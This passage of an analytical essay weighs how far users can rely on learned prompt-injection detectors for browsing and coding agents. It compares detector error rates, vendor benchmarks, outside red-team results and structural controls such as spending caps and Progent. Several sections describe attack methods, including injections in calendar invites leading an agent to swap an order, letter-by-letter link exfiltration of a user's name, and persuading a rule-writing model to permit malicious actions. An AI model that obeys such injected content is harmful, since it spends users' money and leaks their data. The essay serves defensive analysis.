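That is about 138 false alarms for every true one. A user who sees a warning would be right to think the page is probably fine, and after a few weeks he might stop reading the warnings. The table repeats the calculation for other detectors under the same assumption.

| Detector | False-positive rate | Hostile pages caught | False alarms per true one |
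|---|---|---|---|
| WARD, larger version | 0.25% | 99.7% | 25 |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, stricter threshold | 0.83% | 97% | 85 |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 1.35% | 98% | 138 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked to classify the page | 4.03% | 80% | 503 |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, reading simplified text | 7.40% | 94% | 789 |
| GPT-6 Astra, asked to classify the page | 14.32% | 97% | 1,483 |

WARD's figures come from different pages, so they aren't directly comparable with the others. Its false-positive rate comes from ordinary web tasks, and its catch rate comes from its own test set, not from the pop-ups it missed.

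Specialised training works on familiar injections. BrowseSafe-Guard has only 0.8 billion parameters, but it outperformed every general model that Chen and colleagues tested. It costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the leading general models. Even at the best ratio in the table, however, most warnings are false. To reduce this to one false alarm per correct warning, BrowseSafe-Guard's developers would have to cut its false-positive rate to about 0.01% without missing more attacks.

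False alarms also interrupt the user's work. If the agent opens 20 pages to compare laptops and BrowseSafe-Guard classifies each independently, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9865²⁰, or about 24%. Chen and colleagues measured the effect when the detector read simplified text and the software blocked every page it flagged. The detector flagged 6.93% of harmless pages, and the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 97.85% to 91.21%.

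The ratio of false alarms to true ones depends heavily on where the vendor uses the detector. Suppose it checks only pages that are about to receive a payment, and 1% of those are hostile. With the same error rates, there would be about 1.4 false alarms for every true one, which most users would probably tolerate. But those error rates are for BrowseSafe-Guard, which looks for injections, and a fake-shop detector would have its own.

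### The developers' own figures

Vendors also retrain the agent's own model, and their published results have improved with each generation. For example, OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded far less often against GPT-6 Astra than against its predecessor.

Anthropic reports results on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. According to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), the test used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios involving coding, software tools and graphical interfaces. The table gives the probability that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

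| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |

The success rate fell by almost two thirds from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. But the description of 1,130 attacks with duplicates removed suggests that they came from a stored collection. If so, the attacker didn't revise them in response to Opus 5, and part of the improvement could come from the attacks getting older.

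Anthropic also ran a test specific to browsing. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time against Opus 5 without extra safeguards, and 0.93% of the time against Sonnet 5. Opus 5, the newer and larger model, did worse on this test but better on the Gray Swan benchmark, so a single ranking of models by robustness would be misleading.

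With a set of safeguards called Auto Mode, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios. Auto Mode scans incoming content for hidden instructions and separately checks risky actions before the agent takes them, so an attacker has to get past both checks as well as the model. This is the best published result for a browsing agent with learned defenses. It is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, since an attack that worked that often would have a 5% chance of failing in all 129 scenarios. Neither The Decoder nor The Space Lab reports how many attempts the attacker had per scenario.

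### What outsiders have found

The closest outside check is the adaptive attack by Chen and colleagues, which succeeded on 31% of tasks against Sonnet 5, more than 30 times the 0.93% that Anthropic reports for the same model. The two results are compatible, because the outside attacker had up to 64 attempts per task and often aimed only to change the agent's answer. But a user who knew only Anthropic's figure would badly underestimate what a patient attacker can do. The outside test didn't include Opus 5 or Auto Mode, so it can't confirm or refute Anthropic's result of zero.

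Some evidence from outside the companies is more favourable. In AgentPhishing, emails tuned against Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash barely changed how either agent behaved.

Security companies have meanwhile kept bypassing the defenses of released products. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, reports that LayerX bypassed the guardrails of several AI browsers, including Atlas and Comet, in June 2026, six months after OpenAI described its trained attacker.

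SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* covers demonstrations by Zenity, another security company, at the Black Hat conference in August. Zenity's researchers manipulated Atlas, Comet, Anthropic's browser extension, Microsoft Edge with Copilot and Google Chrome with Gemini by putting injections in calendar invitations, emails and social media posts. In one case, the Atlas agent ordered something cheap from Amazon and then got Amazon's shopping assistant to swap it for an Xbox.

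Chrome with Gemini was the hardest to manipulate. The researchers couldn't get it to access local files, and it opened a malicious address only when they split the address into pieces for Gemini to reassemble. SC Media also reports that OpenAI had already announced the end of Atlas, which cuts short the public record of an agent retrained this way.

Two further results concern other kinds of agent. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) describes a researcher who got Anthropic's coding agent to run an attacker's code up to 80% of the time. Anthropic said the agent was working as designed. The security vendor PromptArmor claims successful attacks on leading models from every provider in *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark of office tasks.

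Companies that sell security products stand to gain from such findings, and most of these demonstrations include no success rate. They show that skilled people could still find working attacks in mid-2026, but not that finding one was as easy as a year earlier. The developers' figures suggest that it had become harder.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

A vendor could also let the agent or the detector reason for longer before it acts, but there is little evidence that this helps. Anthropic measured its 3.7% for Opus 5 with reasoning turned on, and The Space Lab gives no matching figure with it turned off. Cuvin and colleagues found that a larger reasoning budget made Gemini 2.5 Flash more susceptible to dark patterns but made no clear difference to OpenAI's o3.

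Detectors that write out more reasoning haven't been better at catching attacks. Cao and colleagues compared WARD with WebAgentGuard, an earlier detector that also writes out its reasoning. The larger version of WebAgentGuard wrote about three times as much per page as WARD and took about ten seconds instead of two. It caught 85% of the attacks on WARD's test pages, while WARD caught more than 99%. The two had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, but it shows that training can matter more than the length of the reasoning.

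Attackers can use extra reasoning too. OpenAI gives its attacking model more computation for each attack by letting it run repeated simulations.

### How often the vendor would have to retrain

If the attempts in WARD's test were independent, an attacker would have needed about 30 on average to get past the smaller detector before the third stage of training, and about 170 afterwards. For the larger detector, the average rises from about 40 to 320. At $2.50 per attempt, the price in the earlier example of a search, the cost of getting past the larger detector rises from about $100 to $800, which one $900 payment would still cover.

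The real cost could be much higher because some pages may be impossible to disguise, a page that gets past the detector must still fool the agent, and the operator needs new accounts if the vendor bans his. In the earlier example, the search cost $5,000 and the page brought in 50 × 5% × $900 = $2,250 a day. If every detector update forced the operator to repeat the search at the same price, the vendor would have to release an update about every two days to make the scam unprofitable. If retraining also made each search six times as expensive, an update every 13 days would be enough.

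A vendor that only blocks the latest attack page therefore has to respond extremely fast, while one that also makes the attacker's next search harder can be slower. OpenAI calls its process a "rapid response loop" but doesn't say how long one round takes.

Vendors also have to act on what they learn. According to SC Media, only one of the five companies, Google, fixed every flaw Zenity reported. The others said they couldn't reproduce some of the flaws, had seen them before or didn't consider them worth fixing.

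Occasional retraining may be enough against attackers who don't adapt to a particular detector. Chen and colleagues sorted the injections from real websites by type, position on the page and goal. They found 279 new combinations in the last quarter of 2025, but only 42, 72 and 19 in the first three quarters of 2026. Most attacks thus took forms that a detector could have learned from earlier attacks, though the collection may have missed subtler ones.

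Retraining has made known attacks fail more often and probably made new ones harder to find, but nobody has yet shown that it gives the defender a lasting advantage. To show that, outsiders would have to attack several successive versions of the same agent, with the same budget and fresh searches each time, and find that successful attacks took more and more effort to find while false alarms stayed low. Until then, premise 4 is a reasonable assumption for anyone deciding how far to trust a detector, though the strongest recent results make it less certain than it was in 2025.

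## From "can be beaten" to "should not be relied on"

According to premise 5, when the user relies on the detector, its error becomes the user's loss. The possible size of that loss depends less on how good the detector is than on which decisions the user or vendor leaves to it.

### Three ways to rely on a detector

A detector can be the only barrier between the user and a fake shop, as when the agent holds the user's card and pays any shop the detector passes. Every fake shop it misses then costs the user whatever that shop can take.

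A detector can also be one layer among several. Suppose it misses 10% of fake shops, and the user, who has to approve each payment, misses half. If their errors were independent, 5% of fake shops would get past both. But a page that fools the detector is more likely to fool the user too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of coding agents that shows how large this effect can be. In the study, 1,053 paid testers were each asked to approve one dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of the commands, and Anthropic's classifier stopped 937. Of the 116 that the classifier let through, the testers stopped only 6, or about 5%, compared with 13.6% overall. Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

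An attacker can also search for a page that beats every layer at once. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still got through when several guardrails worked together. A second layer adds the most protection when it depends on something the page can't influence, such as a spending cap.

Finally, a vendor can use a detector's results to justify giving the agent more authority. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* announces that the company's browser agent can now act without asking the user to approve every step. A classifier checks whether each action is safe and whether it matches the user's request. Anthropic says its defenses gave it the confidence to offer the agent to all paying customers. In its tests with these safeguards, no prompt injections succeeded against Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. A purchase from the fake laptop shop, however,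 does match the user's request, so checking for a match is unlikely to stop it.

Giving an agent more authority can cancel out the benefit of better detection. Suppose an agent without a detector falls for 30% of fake shops, so its user limits it to $50 purchases. He then loses at most $15 on average per fake shop the agent encounters. A detector reduces the rate to 2%, and he raises the limit to $5,000. The agent is now fooled 15 times less often, but the average loss can reach $100. If scammers adapt and the rate climbs back to 30%, the average loss can reach $1,500. He may think the convenience is worth the risk, but he should base that decision on the rate after scammers have adapted.

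### When the miss rate matters

The expected loss is

hostile visits × miss rate × loss per success

Suppose two users each let an agent make 50 purchases a year, and each agent comes across one fake laptop shop that year. The first user's card issuer refunds all but $50 of any fraud. The second user has saved a debit card for an account with $5,000 in it, and his bank refunds nothing, so a scammer with the card number can empty the account.

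This section uses a miss rate of 2% before scammers adapt and 65% afterwards. The 2% is roughly the average success rate of the original injections that Chen and colleagues tried on seven agents, and the 65% is the rate their adaptive attacker reached against GPT-5.5. Neither is a measured miss rate for fake shops, and the adaptive attacker had up to 64 attempts per task, so the figures serve only as low and high cases.

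| Expected loss per year | 2% miss rate | 65% miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Loss limited to $50 | $1 | $32.50 |
| Loss limited to $5,000 | $100 | $3,250 |

The user with the $50 limit loses less to scammers who have adapted than the other user loses to scammers who haven't.

Now suppose each user could approve every purchase himself. This takes $1 worth of his attention each time, or $50 a year, and (generously) stops every payment to a fake shop. For the user with the $50 limit, approval costs more than it saves even at a 65% miss rate. For the user with $5,000 at risk, it pays for itself even at 2%. Neither decision depends on whether scammers adapt. It does depend on that when the possible loss lies between

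$50 / 0.65 ≈ $77 and $50 / 0.02 = $2,500

The $900 laptop falls in this range. If the user can lose at most $900, his expected loss at a 2% miss rate is $18, so approving every purchase isn't worth the trouble. At a 65% miss rate it is $585, and approval is clearly worth it. A user who trusted the 2% rate from a static test would wrongly skip approval.

These averages don't show that a refund moves most of the loss to the card issuer or its customers, or that many customers can lose money at once because one page may fool many copies of the same agent. If a vendor had 100,000 customers with $5,000 each at risk, their combined expected loss would rise from $10 million to $325 million a year, perhaps within weeks of a scammer finding the right page.

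### People and spam filters can be beaten too

One objection is that the same argument would rule out relying on people, spam filters and banks' fraud detectors, which we do every day. People fall for fake shops, spam filters let spam through, and fraud detectors miss fraudulent payments. Scammers also adapt to all three. OpenAI likewise compares prompt injection to scams on people, and wants users to trust its agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague.

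The objection works against anyone who says that a beatable detector is useless. But people rarely rely on these defenses alone when a mistake would be serious. A missed spam email usually wastes a few seconds, and a bank that misses a fraudulent payment can sometimes reverse it. OpenAI gives the example of a customer support worker who can issue refunds. His employer expects some customers to deceive him, so its software limits how much he can refund. The comparison with people therefore supports the advice not to make a detector the only barrier before an action that could do serious harm.

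A human check may not be any better. In the study of dangerous commands, the testers stopped about 17% of them early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's performance stayed flat. Outside the study, users of the coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier.

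Anthropic produced these figures about a product it sells. The testers had no projects of their own at stake, and nobody had revised the commands to fool the classifier. Someone buying a $900 laptop would probably look more closely than a developer dismissing his fiftieth prompt. But if approval stopped only 13.6% of payments to fake shops, then at a 65% miss rate it would save the buyer about $80 a year instead of $585. Even Willison, who distrusts learned defenses, accepts that the classifier is better than asking people to approve everything, though he notes that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

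The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison with scams misleading. Scams exploit inattention and misplaced trust, which training can reduce in people, while prompt injection exploits a technical flaw, the model's inability to separate instructions from data. This point is fair for injections but weaker for the fake laptop shop, which deceives agents much as it deceives people. For the shop, a more important difference is that human shoppers differ from one another, whereas many users share the same agent.

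### Raising the attacker's costs

Another objection is that most security only makes attacks harder. Locks are worth having even though burglars can break a window. OpenAI describes its aim as continuously making exploitation harder, and there is some evidence that learned defenses do this. Willison reports on a public challenge to extract secrets from an email assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, which had been instructed never to reveal credentials or run code in response to an email. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and all failed. Willison takes this as a sign that training has made injections much harder. He still advises against using such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage, because someone with a better method might succeed.

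The objection is correct, but it also limits when a defense can be relied on. A defense that costs $14,000 to beat should deter a scammer who expects to make $2,000 from beating it, but not one who expects $90,000 from a hundred laptop payments. Anyone who relies on such a defense therefore has to keep the attacker's possible gain below the cost of the attack. They also have to know that cost, and published estimates may be too high because they reflect only the attacks researchers have tried.

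*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between reducing incidents and bounding them. It cites Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, where an adaptive attacker's success rate rose from 4.7% with one attempt to 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. By contrast, if software limits the agent to $1,200 a month, the user can't lose more than that through the agent's payments, however many times the attacker tries.

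### Structural controls fail too

The hardest objection to answer is that the alternatives have the same problem. A spending cap applies equally to real and fake shops, so the user's $1,200 limit lets the fake laptop shop take its $900. A list of approved merchants would stop the payment, but it would also block every honest shop that isn't on the list. Neither control helps if the agent tells the user that the fake shop is genuine and he pays it himself. Narisetty and colleagues count such misleading text among the harms that limits on actions can't prevent.

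They also describe tasks in which untrusted content has to influence what the agent does, such as adding a meeting to the calendar if an email asks for one. Shopping is another. Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* quotes a secure-design paper's rule that untrusted input must never be able to trigger a consequential action. An agent that strictly followed this rule couldn't buy a laptop from any page it had read.

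Structural controls can also have holes. Willison describes a tool that let Claude open only web addresses that the user had typed, a search had returned or an earlier page had linked to. The restriction was meant to stop an attacker from having Claude put private data into an address. A researcher built a site with a link for each letter, and Claude spelled out the user's name by following the links. The researcher also obtained the user's home city and employer. Anthropic closed the hole by no longer letting the tool follow links from pages it had fetched. No new wording on a page can reopen that route, whereas a retrained detector may still miss a reworded attack. But somebody had to find the hole before it could be closed, so structural controls need adaptive testing too.

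Narisetty and colleagues at the security company LaunchSafe argue that this testing has barely begun. They study "out-of-band" defenses, which enforce rules on an agent's actions from outside the model. Developers had mostly tested these defenses on fixed attacks. Many learned defenses had looked strong in the same kind of test before Nasr and colleagues broke them.

The researchers tested Progent, which checks every tool call against a list of permitted tools and arguments. Ordinary code does the checking, but a language model writes the list for each task and can extend it as the agent receives new information. Progent's developers had reported that it cut the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, and that the rate stayed between about 0.5% and 4.2% in their own adaptive tests.

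Narisetty and colleagues used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, both to run the agent and to write Progent's rules. They paired eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo applications with every available injection, and ran the whole test three times. Their adaptive attack targeted the model that writes the rules. It presented the malicious action as a harmless, already authorised step, so that the model would add it to the list of allowed actions.

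| | No defense, fixed attack | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, email and calendar | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack success, average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User tasks completed, average | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

We can't judge Progent from the email and calendar results, because the attacks failed there without it. In the example the researchers examined, the user asked for a summary of his appointments, and the agent read the injection but only answered the question. In the other two applications, Progent reduced the average attack success rate from about 39% to 6% with the fixed attack and 4% with the adaptive one.

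An adaptive attack that does worse than a fixed one is probably a weak attack. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the milder wording meant to persuade the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey. They wrote a single template by hand and didn't revise it when it failed, so their attack was much weaker than the searches Nasr and colleagues ran. A real attacker could also choose whichever version worked better in each application. The researchers say the result is consistent with such defenses being harder to beat than detectors, but doesn't prove it. The study hasn't been peer-reviewed, and LaunchSafe bases its own security tools on this approach.

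With Progent, the agent also completed far fewer of the user's tasks, and each task took about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

Narisetty and colleagues did not test an attack that uses only permitted actions, though they name it as their next step. For the fake laptop shop, this is the most important missing test. If Progent's rules allow a payment of up to $1,200 to any shop, the agent can pay the fake one without breaking them. The study therefore offers some support for structural controls against attackers who want the agent to do something unrelated to its task, but almost none against those who want it to do its task with the wrong shop.

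This answers only part of the objection. A structural control can limit a loss whether or not the page is honest, so the limit still holds if a lie fools the agent. But if the user needs to allow large payments to unfamiliar shops, the limit has to be high, and someone or something still has to judge whether the shop is honest.

### Where researchers and companies stand

Willison has the strictest standard. When Anthropic reported in August 2025 that new safeguards had cut the success rate of attacks on its browser agent from 23.6% to 11.2%, Willison (2025) called the lower figure catastrophic. He dismisses products that claim to catch 95% of attacks because he considers 95% "very much a failing grade" for web application security. He argues, as he does against a 99% filter, that attackers will look for whatever still gets through.

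Willison prefers controls that don't depend on an AI's judgement, such as sandboxes that restrict an agent's access to files and networks. He praises OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which limits the network requests that could carry stolen data out of ChatGPT. OpenAI's head of security recommends it only for people at elevated risk, because it makes the product less useful. Willison also points to the attack that got Anthropic's coding agent to run malicious code up to 80% of the time. In a few runs, the agent noticed the malware and tried to stop it, but the safety classifier that had let the malware start blocked the command to end it.

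OpenAI both trains its agents and limits what they can do. It says that filtering inputs isn't enough and recommends giving an agent the controls that a human in the same job would have. When software in ChatGPT detects that the agent is about to send information from the conversation to a third party, it blocks the transmission or asks the user to confirm. OpenAI also designed Atlas to ask for confirmation before a purchase, and advised users to keep the agent logged out of their accounts where possible. But OpenAI expects that a sufficiently intelligent model will eventually resist social engineering better than a person, though using one may not always be practical or affordable.

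Google takes a similar approach with Gemini Spark, a personal agent. According to Google's description, quoted by Willison, each task runs in a temporary, isolated virtual machine, a gateway controls what data can leave, and the agent never receives the user's login details. Researchers at Google DeepMind also helped develop CaMeL, which tracks where data came from and checks whether the agent may use it for a given action. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that its developers found ways to leak information past it.

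Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, see some practical value in detectors because they are easy to deploy and block some opportunistic attacks.

Anthropic has gone furthest in using learned defenses to justify giving browser agents more authority. In November 2025, it wrote that even a 1% attack success rate was a meaningful risk and that no browser agent was immune. Its best result then was a 1.4% success rate per attack, for Opus 4.5 with safeguards, and the attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment. If those attempts had been independent, at least one would have succeeded in about 76% of the environments.

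By August 2026, Anthropic was making its classifier the default in place of manual approval for most individual users of its coding agent. It cited a test by the outside firm Trajectory Labs in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. The firm had tuned the attacks on an older model, Opus 4.7, so the test measured whether those attacks would transfer, not whether an attacker could adapt to the new defenses. Apollo Research separately attacked the classifier directly. Anthropic strengthened it in response, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

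Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier doesn't eliminate risk and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. It also lets companies restrict its browser agent to approved websites. Anthropic and Willison therefore agree that a classifier shouldn't be the only safeguard when the stakes are high enough. They disagree about routine work, where Anthropic now lets the classifier replace human approval and Willison still wants a sandbox.
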